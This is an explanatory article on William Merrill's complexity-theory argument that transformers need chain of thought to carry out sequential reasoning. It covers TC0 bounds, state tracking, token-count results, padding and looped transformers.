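# William Merrill's argument that chain of thought is needed for sequential reasoning

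## What Merrill claims, and why a single forward pass is limited

Chain of thought (CoT) is text that a language model generates and then reads back before it answers. William Merrill, a theorist of language models, argues that models need this text to solve some problems. The transformer, the neural network behind most language models, can do only highly parallel computation when it must answer immediately, and many problems seem to need steps that build on one another. Generating intermediate tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) lets the model perform those steps in sequence. In a March 2024 *Quanta Magazine* article, *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, Merrill called transformers "quite weak" if "you just expect an immediate answer."

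Merrill earned a doctorate at New York University and is now an assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and works part-time at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), according to the Toyota institute's page *Dr. William Merrill*. Merrill began working on transformers in 2021, near the end of a two-year fellowship at Ai2 spent analysing other kinds of neural network with techniques poorly suited to the transformer's parallel design. Shortly before leaving, Merrill began talking with Ashish Sabharwal, an Ai2 researcher who had studied complexity theory before moving into AI, and they came to suspect that this theory could identify the transformer's limits. Sabharwal told Quanta Magazine that the transformer looked like a simple model, so "there must be some limitations that one can just nail down."

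### How a transformer computes

A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention heads compare each position in the text with the others and take a weighted average of their vectors, with more weight on the relevant ones. A feedforward network then transforms the result. Each position in a layer depends only on the layer below, so the hardware can compute all the positions at once. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token.

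Recurrent neural networks, an older design, process a text one token at a time and update an internal state at each, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 updates in a row. During training, a transformer can predict every token of a text at the same time, each from the tokens before it, because the whole text already exists. Engineers can therefore spread the work over many processors, which made very large models affordable. According to Quanta Magazine, the largest networks before the transformer had a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the largest transformers of 2024 had more than a trillion.

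After training, this advantage largely disappears, because the words to predict do not exist yet. The model generates one token, appends it to the input and runs again. In 2022 a team at Google showed that prompting a model to write out its solution step by step let it solve problems that had seemed too hard for it, and this technique, called chain of thought, became common. Merrill and Sabharwal first studied what a model can do without generating intermediate tokens, when it must answer in a single forward pass.

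### Circuits, TC0, NC1 and P

They used circuit complexity, the branch of complexity theory that deals with parallel computation. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, with no loops, that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. Depth corresponds to time on a machine with unlimited processors, because gates that do not depend on each other can compute at the same time. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

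*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, gives the standard definitions of the three classes of problems that matter most here. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using AND, OR and NOT gates together with majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1. A gate may take any number of inputs. In NC1, gates take at most two inputs, and the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. P is the class of problems that an ordinary sequential computer can solve in polynomial time.

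The constant-depth circuits in TC0 can still sort lists and multiply and divide integers. But as far as anyone can tell, they can't carry out a chain of dependent steps that lengthens with the input.

Two further classes lie between NC1 and P. L contains the problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows only as log n, and NL is its nondeterministic counterpart, in which the machine may guess and then check. Each class contains the one before it:

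TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

Nobody has proved that any of these steps is strict, or even that TC0 and P differ, so theorists use complete problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation. If TC0 circuits could solve one NC1-complete problem, they could solve every problem in NC1.

### Why a fixed stack of layers stays in TC0

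In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022; journal version 2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can simulate any transformer whose numbers have logarithmic precision. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, k of its inputs are 1. Threshold circuits of this depth and size define the same class, TC0, as those built from majority gates.

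The precision assumption means that on an input of n tokens, every value inside the network fits into c log n bits for some constant c. That is enough for a position to point to a few other positions, but too little to pack the whole input into one value. Logarithmic precision is a compromise between constant precision and the infinite precision allowed in earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any computer. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is more restrictive than a number of bits that grows with n. But in a theory with constant precision, attention spread evenly over a long enough text would give each position a weight that rounds down to zero.

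The proof converts the network into a circuit one layer at a time, mostly using lookup tables. A value of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible settings, so a table with one row per setting has polynomial size. With n = 1,000 and c = 2, a value has about 20 bits and the table has about a million rows. A circuit of depth 3 can store this table, with NOT gates at the bottom, an AND gate to recognise each row, and an OR gate for each bit of output. A circuit can therefore compute any function of a few such values in three levels, however complicated the function is.

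An attention head at position i computes

a_i = Σ_j [ s(h_i, h_j) / Z_i ] · h_j, with Z_i = Σ_j s(h_i, h_j)

where h_j is the vector at position j, s scores how relevant position j is to position i, and Z_i makes the weights add up to one. The scores come from lookup tables, for all positions in parallel, at a cost of 3 levels. Adding n of them to get Z_i is the one operation that involves the whole input. Threshold circuits can do it, with rounding, in a constant depth that Merrill and Sabharwal write as d⊕. Dividing and multiplying take another 3 levels of tables, the outer sum another d⊕, and the feedforward network, which sees only the values at its own position, a last 3. One layer therefore needs depth 9 + 2d⊕. A transformer with d layers, plus 3 levels to encode the input, needs

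3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d

and n does not appear in the formula. A longer input makes the circuit wider and leaves its depth alone.

The argument treats the scoring function and the feedforward network as arbitrary tables, so more data or better parameters cannot remove the bound. Adding layers increases the depth, but only to another constant.

In a second, more technical theorem, Merrill and Sabharwal show that one machine with logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for any input length n. Without this condition, called uniformity, the circuits for different lengths could be unrelated, and a circuit family could "solve" even undecidable problems because someone could wire the right answer into each circuit. With uniformity, it makes sense to compare transformers with classes such as L and P.

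Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024). They compared attention layers with the rounds in which parallel machines exchange messages, and showed that a fixed number of either can efficiently simulate a fixed number of the other. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey from August 2026, reports that essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought tend to place them inside TC0.

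### Five objects and a light switch

Suppose objects A to E start in boxes 1 to 5, in that order. The input lists n swaps, each naming two boxes, and the model must output where each object ends up. If the swaps are boxes 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, the order changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, and A finishes in box 5. If the first two swaps came in the opposite order, A would finish in box 3.

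A person with a notepad can do this easily. There are only 120 possible arrangements, and each swap turns one into another, so a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) solves the problem in n steps. This is a simple case of state tracking. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a version of this example with swapped balls and shows that more natural tasks contain the same structure, such as following the pieces in a chess game from a list of each move's start and end squares.

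The swaps can be combined in a tree rather than strictly from left to right. Two neighbouring swaps combine into one rearrangement, two of those rearrangements combine into another, and so on. The tree has 10 levels for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. This method puts the problem in NC1. But a transformer has the same number of layers however long the list is, so a single forward pass would need a shortcut that avoids the tree.

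A constant-depth circuit can compute the final state of a light switch. Given a list of n moments at which someone either presses the switch or does nothing, the final state depends only on whether the number of presses is odd. The circuit can test every odd k in parallel, with one threshold gate checking for at least k presses and another for at most k. An AND gate joins each pair and an OR gate combines the results, so the depth is 3 for any n.

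Order matters for the boxes and not for the switch, but that explains only part of the difference. Order also matters with four objects, and tracking them stays in TC0. The 24 rearrangements of four objects form a solvable group, meaning one that breaks down into a short series of pieces in which order does not matter. Constant-depth circuits can handle these pieces one after another. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form a group, S5, that does not break down this way. Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking the state of any finite non-solvable group is NC1-complete.

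Barrington's proof uses rearrangements of five objects to imitate logic gates. Suppose one bit controls whether a rearrangement σ is applied, and another bit controls τ. The sequence applies σ if its bit is on, then τ if its bit is on, then undoes the first step, then undoes the second. If either bit is off, everything cancels. If both are on, and σ and τ are well chosen, a rearrangement is left over, so the sequence has computed AND. With five objects, the leftover can serve as the σ of another such sequence, and this nesting can continue to any depth. With four or fewer, nothing is left over after a few levels. Each level of gates makes the list of rearrangements four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth gives a list of polynomial length. Such lists can therefore encode any NC1 computation. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that any other state-tracking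 task in this family can thus be converted into tracking permutations of five or more objects.

### What falls out of reach, and on which conjecture

A single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0, so it cannot solve a problem that is complete for a larger class. Each such result depends on the unproved assumption that the class in question is larger than TC0.

| Problem | Complete for | Out of reach of one forward pass if |
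|---|---|---|
| Simulating every finite automaton, including the five-object swaps | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Deciding whether a path joins two points in an undirected graph | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| The same question when the links run one way only | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Solving linear equalities with no negative unknowns | P | TC0 ≠ P |

The assumptions get safer towards the bottom of the table. If TC0 differs from NC1, it differs from every class that contains NC1, so the first conjecture is enough for the whole table. But TC0 could equal NC1 and still be smaller than P. The swapping problem, the clearest illustration of Merrill's argument, therefore depends on the strongest of the four assumptions.

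The row on linear equalities needs a qualification. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the task as finding x such that Ax = b, but the standard P-complete version also forbids negative entries in x. Without that restriction, known parallel algorithms solve the system in a depth of about (log n)², so the task is probably not P-complete. It still seems too hard for a single forward pass. Strobl and colleagues cite a 2023 observation by Feng and colleagues that solving linear equations modulo a prime is at least as hard as anything in NC1, so a single pass cannot do it if TC0 ≠ NC1.

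The permanent of a matrix, a sum built like the determinant but without the minus signs, can be ruled out for a single forward pass without relying on any conjecture. Allender proved in 1999 that it lies outside TC0 under a strict form of the uniformity condition, and Merrill and Sabharwal later tightened their bound on transformers to that same form. But the permanent is far harder than the problems people usually associate with step-by-step reasoning. Merrill and colleagues say that no problem in P is known unconditionally to be outside TC0.

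AI systems settled a number of old problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so claims that a separation is unproved needed rechecking. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 open problems, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation. The complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of them brings P versus NP any closer to being resolved. His online index of the theoretical computer science results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), lists no separation between any two of the classes in the table. The closest result shows that random choices add no power to computation with logarithmic memory, which makes the randomized classes equal to L.

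In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proof shows that computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes more than polynomially many operations. This does not carry over to threshold circuits, which work on bits and can do much that such algebraic circuits may be unable to do. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. A paper from the same month, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), still calls TC0 ≠ NC1 "the standard conjecture". According to the online list *Open problems in complexity theory*, with entries checked in August 2026, even a proof that non-uniform TC0 does not contain NEXP, a class with exponential running times, would be a new result.

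If someone proved that TC0 = NC1, the argument that transformers can't track state in one pass would no longer hold. But the proof wouldn't show that they can, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what they can compute in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether transformers can solve every problem in TC0.

The exclusions also cover only exact solutions that work on arbitrarily long inputs. A transformer may easily solve any of these problems on short inputs, and it may solve most long instances but fail on some. The theorem doesn't specify the length at which a particular model must start to fail. It concerns expressibility, meaning whether any setting of the parameters would work, not whether training would find one.

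### The parallelism tradeoff

The proof relies on the transformer being highly parallel, which led Merrill and Sabharwal to conjecture that any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will have similar limits. Their abstract says they "speculatively introduce" this idea, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. If it holds, the property that made huge models affordable to train also limits what they can compute in one pass, which would be a weakness of scaling itself rather than of one design. Merrill has also lectured on the idea at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science, and the summary in Class Central's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* presents it just as tentatively.

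The best evidence for the conjecture so far comes from state-space models, such as S4 and Mamba. These networks carry a state forward from token to token, like a recurrent network, and their designers hoped this would make them better at sequential problems. Merrill and colleagues proved that these models are also limited to TC0. The update from one state to the next is simple enough for a constant-depth circuit to compute all the updates together, which also makes the models fast to train.

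In the same paper, however, Merrill and colleagues show that a one-layer model can solve the five-object problem after a small change, which lets the matrix that updates the state depend more freely on the input. They describe the modified model as similarly parallelizable to other state-space models. How strict the tradeoff is therefore depends largely on what "as parallelizable" means. If it means constant depth, the tradeoff follows almost directly from the definition of TC0. If it means fast enough to train on modern hardware, a depth that grows with log n may be acceptable, and that much depth is enough for NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal also allow that the restriction may help learning by narrowing the solutions a network can reach, though they say they have no evidence for this.

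The tradeoff, whatever its exact form, applies within a forward pass. Training needs that pass to be parallel, while generation is serial, producing one token after another. The 2022 theorem explicitly excludes transformers that condition on their own previous output. Merrill and Sabharwal studied such transformers in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) and proved that intermediate tokens add computational power.

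## How intermediate tokens supply sequential steps, and how many are needed

Within a forward pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. The top layer's result at one position can't reach the bottom layer at the next, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another. Generating a token gets around this limit. The top layer's result selects the token, the token joins the input, and the next forward pass reads it at the bottom layer. The token therefore stores a state that the next pass can process with all its layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries fewer than 17 bits, so a larger state has to be spread over many tokens.

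According to Quanta Magazine, Pablo Barceló and two other researchers proved in 2019 that an idealised transformer that reads its own output back can be as powerful as any computer. Their proof relied on unrealistic assumptions, including infinite precision. In May 2023, five months before Merrill and Sabharwal published their results, Feng, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University obtained results under more realistic assumptions. Their paper, *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studies arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime. These problems are too hard for a single forward pass if TC0 ≠ NC1. The team constructed transformers of constant size that solve them by writing out the working in ordinary mathematical notation. A five-layer transformer simplifies an arithmetic expression one operation at a time, and a four-layer one solves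 equations by eliminating one variable at a time. The team extended the method to dynamic programming algorithms, which solve a problem by solving and storing smaller versions of it. Merrill and Sabharwal asked more generally which problems become solvable with a chain of a given length.

### Six swaps in seven tokens

The five-object problem shows the simplest case. Suppose the input lists six swaps and the vocabulary has one token for each of the 120 possible arrangements. The model then generates this chain:

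| Token | Swap applied | Arrangement recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | ABCDE |
| 2 | boxes 1 and 3 | CBADE |
| 3 | boxes 3 and 5 | CBEDA |
| 4 | boxes 4 and 2 | CDEBA |
| 5 | boxes 5 and 2 | CAEBD |
| 6 | boxes 1 and 4 | BAECD |
| 7 | boxes 3 and 2 | BEACD |

The model can now answer that object A is in box 3. The first token records the starting arrangement and each swap adds one more token, so n swaps take n + 1 intermediate tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* proves that the same method works for every finite automaton.

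To produce each new token, the model needs the last arrangement and the next swap. The last arrangement is the newest token, so it is already at the current position. One attention head computes how many arrangements the model has written so far, and another fetches the swap with that number. A feedforward network then looks up the result. There are 120 possible arrangements and ten possible swaps among five boxes, so the lookup table has 120 × 10 = 1,200 entries, however long the list of swaps is.

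Fetching the right swap is the hard part, because attention computes averages and not counts. A head that spreads its attention evenly over k positions, one holding a 1 and the rest holding 0, produces 1/k. Counts made at different places in the text therefore come out as fractions with different denominators. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that transformers already contain. They encode a pair of numbers as

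φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²)

Multiplying x and y by the same positive number leaves φ unchanged. So φ(x/i, 1/i) equals φ(x, 1), and the denominator i disappears. To compare two numbers q and k, an attention head takes the inner product of their codes:

φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This equals 1 when q = k and is smaller otherwise (about 0.997 for 3 and 4, for example). A head that attends only to the highest score therefore finds the exact match. The margin shrinks as the numbers grow, but between i − 1 and i it is at least 1/(2i⁴), which a transformer with logarithmic precision can still detect.

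Li and colleagues tested the mechanism by training small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Some models learned only from final answers, while others also had every intermediate arrangement as a training target but did not receive those arrangements as input. The rest learned to generate the arrangements as a chain of thought. Only the chain-of-thought models did well, and accuracy without a chain mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing one of five. The extra training information therefore can't explain the gap. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow models could do well at moderate lengths with intermediate targets but no chain of thought. One weakness of the comparison is that, to save computation, the researchers scored the chain-of-thought models on whether they predicted every token of a correct chain supplied to them, rather than having them generate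 the whole chain.

### Simulating a Turing machine

A finite automaton can store only a limited amount of data. A Turing machine, the standard model of a sequential computer, adds tapes divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol under each tape's head, then follows a fixed table to write new symbols, move each head by at most one cell and change its internal state. Merrill taught a way to simulate a Turing machine with chain of thought at a July 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues edited the seminar's proceedings, *Theory of Neural Language Models*.

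A transformer can add tokens but can't overwrite them, so it can't directly keep an up-to-date copy of a tape. In Merrill's construction, each token instead records what changed in one step: the new state, the symbols written and the head movements. The model uses these records to reconstruct the contents of the one cell it needs on each tape.

Suppose a head starts at cell 0. It writes *a* and moves right, writes *b* and moves right, then writes *c* and moves left. To simulate the fourth step, the model does the following:

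1. An attention head adds up the moves so far. Here +1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the tape head is at cell 1.
2. Another attention head finds the most recent step that wrote to cell 1. That was the second step, so the current symbol is *b*. If several steps wrote to the same cell, a small bonus for later positions makes the newest one win. If none did, the cell is blank.
3. A feedforward network looks up the machine's next action in the fixed table, and the model writes it as one new token.

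The input tape works the same way, except that the second head looks up the original input symbol. Simulating a machine for t steps therefore takes t tokens, plus any needed to write out the result. The vocabulary depends on the machine's states and tapes but not on the length of the input. Because the tape's contents are spread across many tokens, logarithmic precision is enough for any computation of polynomial length. The classical proof that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines stores the whole tape in the network's numbers, which need more digits the longer the machine runs.

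The construction assumes three things about the transformer. The first is saturated attention, in which each head divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. Real attention gives every position some weight. The second is strict causal masking, which lets each position attend to earlier positions but not to itself, whereas standard models allow both. The automaton construction works without this restriction. The third is projected pre-norm. Standard transformers normalise a position's whole vector before each sublayer, but here a sublayer may first select part of the vector and normalise only that. Merrill and Sabharwal added this condition after David Chiang of the University of Notre Dame noticed that an earlier version of their paper did not match the standard design.

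These assumptions are needed only to show what chain of thought can do, and the limits below hold with or without them. In a similar positive result, Li and colleagues showed that T tokens are enough to evaluate any Boolean circuit with T gates, using constant precision and vectors whose size grows as log n. Each token records the output of one gate, and attention retrieves the inputs to the next gate. Their construction stores the circuit's layout in the vectors that mark positions, so its parameters may differ for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses the same parameters for all lengths.

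### What t tokens are worth

CoT(t(n)) is the class of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens on inputs of length n. TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, and SPACE(t(n)) those it can solve with about t(n) cells of memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* relates them as follows:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

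CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), up to logarithmic factors

The Turing machine simulation establishes the first inclusion. The memory bound holds because TC0 lies inside L, so a Turing machine can compute a forward pass with only logarithmic working memory. It stores the t tokens generated so far, computes the next one from scratch, erases its intermediate work and repeats. For the time bound, the machine processes n + t positions and compares each with at most n + t earlier ones, which takes about (n + t)² operations on short numbers.

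The gap between t and t² + n² exists because each forward pass does a lot of parallel work. A Turing machine needs n steps just to read n bits and check whether they are all 1, but a transformer can do this with no intermediate tokens. The number of tokens is therefore only a rough measure of how much computation a model has done.

With a chain of about log n tokens for an input of n symbols, the memory bound places the model in L, slightly above TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find any concrete problem that such a short chain would help with. Li and colleagues then tightened the bound to TC0 by having a circuit try every possible chain at once. If each token is one bit, there are only polynomially many chains of length c log n, since 2^(c log n) = n^c. For example, an input of 1,000 symbols with a ten-bit chain has 1,024 possible chains.

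For every token of every candidate chain, the circuit contains a copy of the transformer that checks whether the model would have produced that token after the ones before it. The model always picks its most probable token, so exactly one chain passes all the checks, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. The checks run in parallel, so the depth remains constant. With a larger fixed vocabulary, the number of chains is still polynomial, but with a higher exponent. If chains were 1,000 tokens long instead of ten, there would be at least 2^1000 of them, and the method would fail.

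**Linear chains.** With about n tokens, a transformer can recognise every regular language, meaning any language a finite automaton can recognise. Some of these languages are NC1-complete, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer can't recognise them without the chain. The memory bound limits linear chains to problems solvable with linear memory. Under the time bound, they can recognise all context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as brackets and programming-language syntax, only if an algorithm can do so in roughly quadratic time. No such algorithm was known when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote.

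About n² tokens are enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a directed graph, an NL-complete problem, by depth-first search. If the chain may have any polynomial length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. This follows from the Turing machine simulation, which lets it solve every problem in P, and the time bound, which rules out any others. Merrill and Sabharwal believed this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They noted that so many forward passes through a large model would probably be impractical. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that chain of thought "might not be the most economical way" around the limits of a single pass.

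### Chains shorter than the input

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that chain of thought only really begins to help when the number of steps grows in proportion to the input. The theorems show that, if TC0 ≠ NC1, log n tokens are too few for some problems outside TC0 and n tokens are enough, which leaves a gap between the two. At Dagstuhl, Sabharwal, Merrill and four colleagues studied that gap.

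They found that for any constant c, some P-complete problem needs only n^(1/c) tokens on inputs of length n. Their proof starts with a P-complete problem that a transformer can solve with m² tokens on inputs of length m, then uses the standard trick of adding meaningless symbols to each input until its length is n = m⁴. For example, an input of 100 symbols becomes one of 100 million. The model still needs about 10,000 tokens, but that is now only the square root of the input length. The problem remains P-complete because adding the symbols is easy.

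So linear length is not a strict threshold. But the trick lengthens the input without changing the amount of reasoning, so it gives no reason to expect short chains to be enough for problems in their usual form.

The group left open whether polylogarithmic chains, with lengths such as (log n)², can solve anything outside TC0. Trying every chain no longer works, because there are at least 2^((log n)²) = n^(log n) of them, which grows faster than any polynomial. Such chains may be useful even inside TC0. Barcelo and colleagues report that a transformer can add n numbers of log n bits each using a chain of about (log n)² tokens. TC0 circuits can do this too, but nobody knew whether a transformer with a fixed number of layers could do it in one pass.

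### How many tokens ordinary problems need

A construction that uses n + 1 tokens does not rule out one that uses far fewer. For the five-object problem, the results so far show only that log n tokens are too few if TC0 ≠ NC1. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved much stronger lower bounds without relying on an unproved conjecture, but for a more restrictive model of attention in which each head attends to exactly one position.

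Their simplest example is parity, the light-switch problem of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. They show that one can fix a small fraction of the input bits so that the attention heads focus on them, which leaves each value in the network dependent on only a constant number of the remaining bits. Each token in the chain also depends on a constant number of bits, so fixing those bits fixes the token. If the chain is much shorter than the input, one can fix every token, and therefore the answer, while leaving most of the input free. But changing any free bit changes the parity, so the fixed answer would be wrong for some inputs. The chain must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

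The same method gives linear lower bounds for several other problems:

- **Multiplication.** Computing the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers takes a chain of length proportional to at least N. A chain of about N log N tokens can produce the whole product, using the Fourier transform, whereas the school method takes about N².
- **Median.** Finding the median of N numbers takes a chain proportional to N. Listing the smaller half of the numbers in order achieves this.
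- **Reachability.** Deciding whether a path joins two points in a directed graph takes a chain about as long as the list of links, even for some graphs where TC0 circuits can solve the problem.

For any problem a finite automaton can solve, a hard-attention transformer either needs no chain of thought or needs one of at least linear length. It needs none exactly when the problem is in AC0, the class defined like TC0 but without majority gates. The five-object problem is outside AC0, so in this model the n + 1 tokens are optimal up to a constant factor.

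It is uncertain how far these bounds apply to other transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers count by averaging over the whole input, which a head that attends to only one position can't do. Parity is in TC0, and some models of transformers can compute it without a chain of thought. The bounds are also for the worst case, so many inputs may need fewer tokens. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a less restricted transformer could learn to solve any of these problems with a much shorter chain.

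Their experiments suggest the lengths are realistic. They trained transformers on parity with strings of up to 500 bits and shortened the chain by keeping only every k-th step. The models succeeded when k was about 3 or less. On the task of finding a median, omitting every second step was sometimes enough to cause failure. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini also produced chains of at least linear length on parity and multiplication.

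### Running ordinary algorithms

The Turing machine simulation uses more tokens than many algorithms need. A Turing machine must move its head cell by cell to reach stored data, while an ordinary computer can go straight to any memory address. A program that takes t steps on a computer may therefore take about t² steps on a Turing machine, and so about t² tokens. In June 2026, Li, Svete and colleagues, including Merrill and Sabharwal, removed most of this overhead in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* by simulating a Word RAM, an idealised computer that can read or change any memory cell in one step.

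The chain of thought records each change to memory as an address and a value, both in binary. To read from memory, attention finds the latest entry with the right address. Addresses and values have about log(n + t) bits, so a simple instruction takes about log(n + t) tokens, and multiplication or division takes about the square of that. For simple instructions, this is optimal up to a constant factor, because writing a w-bit number in a fixed alphabet takes about w tokens.

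Sorting a million items takes about 20 million steps on such a computer. Ignoring constant factors, going through a Turing machine could take 20 trillion tokens, while the new construction takes about 500 million.

The proof has three versions, each of which modifies the standard transformer. One lets the network's width grow as (log n)², so longer inputs require new parameters. The other two keep the width fixed, but one feeds vectors as well as tokens back into the model, and the other adds a single recurrent layer. The difficulty for a plain transformer of fixed width is converting numbers between the layer-norm code, which attention can match, and the bits written in the chain. Conversion in either direction takes several steps, and the model has to carry partial results from one step to the next. It is still unknown whether such a transformer can do this with ordinary tokens alone.

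## What the argument implies for reasoning models and test-time compute

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought before they answer. This is one way to use test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Another is to generate many short attempts independently and combine them by majority vote or by having a checker pick the best. The two methods can use the same number of tokens, but Merrill's argument implies that they are not interchangeable, because independent attempts add parallel computation, which a transformer already has plenty of, without adding sequential steps.

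### One long chain against many short ones

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) tested this on a graph problem in *Let Me Think!*. The input gives the links of a graph made of two separate, identical parts, a starting point, and one possible destination in each part. The model must decide which destination the start connects to, so random guessing is right half the time.

Their theorem assumes that some problem in L lies outside TC0. One chain of polynomial length solves every case, because the model can carry out a breadth-first search. But a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does no better than guessing as the graphs grow. Each short chain is a TC0 computation, and a majority gate can count the votes, so the whole procedure stays in TC0.

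Constant-length chains are an extreme case. To study longer ones, Mirtaheri and colleagues assumed that each step can look up the neighbours of only one point, which an earlier step must have reached. They designed "bridge" graphs, in which the route passes through a series of stages, each with a short path and one twice as long. With d stages and short paths of length l, a run of slightly more than 2ld lookups almost always succeeds when d is large. A run of slightly fewer than 1.5ld does little better than guessing, even though the shortest route has only ld links. The number of these shorter runs needed for a majority vote to succeed grows exponentially with d. So shortening the chain by about a quarter can require exponentially many extra attempts.

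The team also trained four-layer transformers on bridge graphs of increasing depth. A model trained on depth-first searches, which explore one branch and then try another, found a valid path every time. On the deepest graphs, a model trained on direct but not always shortest paths found one in 11% of cases, and a model trained only on shortest paths never did. The shortest-path model couldn't predict which branch was right. Its success rate matched the chance of guessing correctly at every junction, which is 1 in 768 on the deepest graphs. Sampling it repeatedly helped only as much as repeated guessing would.

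Three open models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a smaller graph. Without a chain of thought, they performed at chance. Their accuracy rose only after about a thousand tokens, partly because they began by describing their approach, and majority voting became useful only then. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the chains. Over four rounds of retraining on its own verified solutions, the direct-path model learned to search for longer, and its accuracy on a medium-sized graph rose from 21% to 92%.

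These results support long reasoning on problems with many dependent steps. But Mirtaheri and colleagues chose their graphs to be hard for short chains, and they assumed the one-lookup rule for transformers without proving it. They also report that once a chain is long enough, running more attempts in parallel can use computation better than lengthening the chain.

### Padding adds parallel work only

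Merrill told Quanta Magazine that writing tokens may not be the most efficient way to get sequential steps, even where those steps are necessary. The main reason, according to his 2025 tutorial in the Dagstuhl proceedings edited by Barcelo and colleagues, is that chain of thought gains sequential power by giving up parallelism, since each token has to wait for the one before it.

Padding replaces the chain of thought with filler tokens, such as dots, placed after the input. Merrill studied this with Jacob Pfau and Samuel Bowman in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). Because the filler tokens don't depend on the model's output, the model can process them all in one pass, which lets it do more work in parallel. Attention over n tokens makes about n² comparisons, which may be too few for a problem that needs n³ simultaneous operations.

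In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomially many padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. This partly answers the question they had left open in 2022, whether transformers can solve every problem in that class, by showing that they can with enough padding.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that this result still holds when the form of attention and the size of the vectors change. It does depend on precision. With a constant number of bits per number, padded transformers of fixed depth can solve only the problems in AC0. Padding doesn't make the computation deeper in either case. If TC0 ≠ NC1, adding a thousand dots can't replace writing out the thousand arrangements in the five-object problem.

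### Looping adds depth without tokens

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, for an input of n tokens, about log₂ n repeats are enough to recognise any regular language, a class of problems that includes tracking the five objects.

The method uses the tree that puts the problem in NC1. Each round merges neighbouring partial results in pairs, doubling the number of swaps each result covers. The difficulty is that the same layers run in every round, so the model has to work out which results to merge next and clear old values before they interfere with new ones. To choose which results to merge, Merrill and Sabharwal built a seven-layer routine that divides small whole numbers and finds the remainder.

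For 1,024 swaps, the chain of thought described earlier takes 1,025 tokens. The looped model repeats an eight-layer block ten times, since log₂ 1,024 = 10, and then applies nine final layers, so it runs 89 layers in total, counting repeats.

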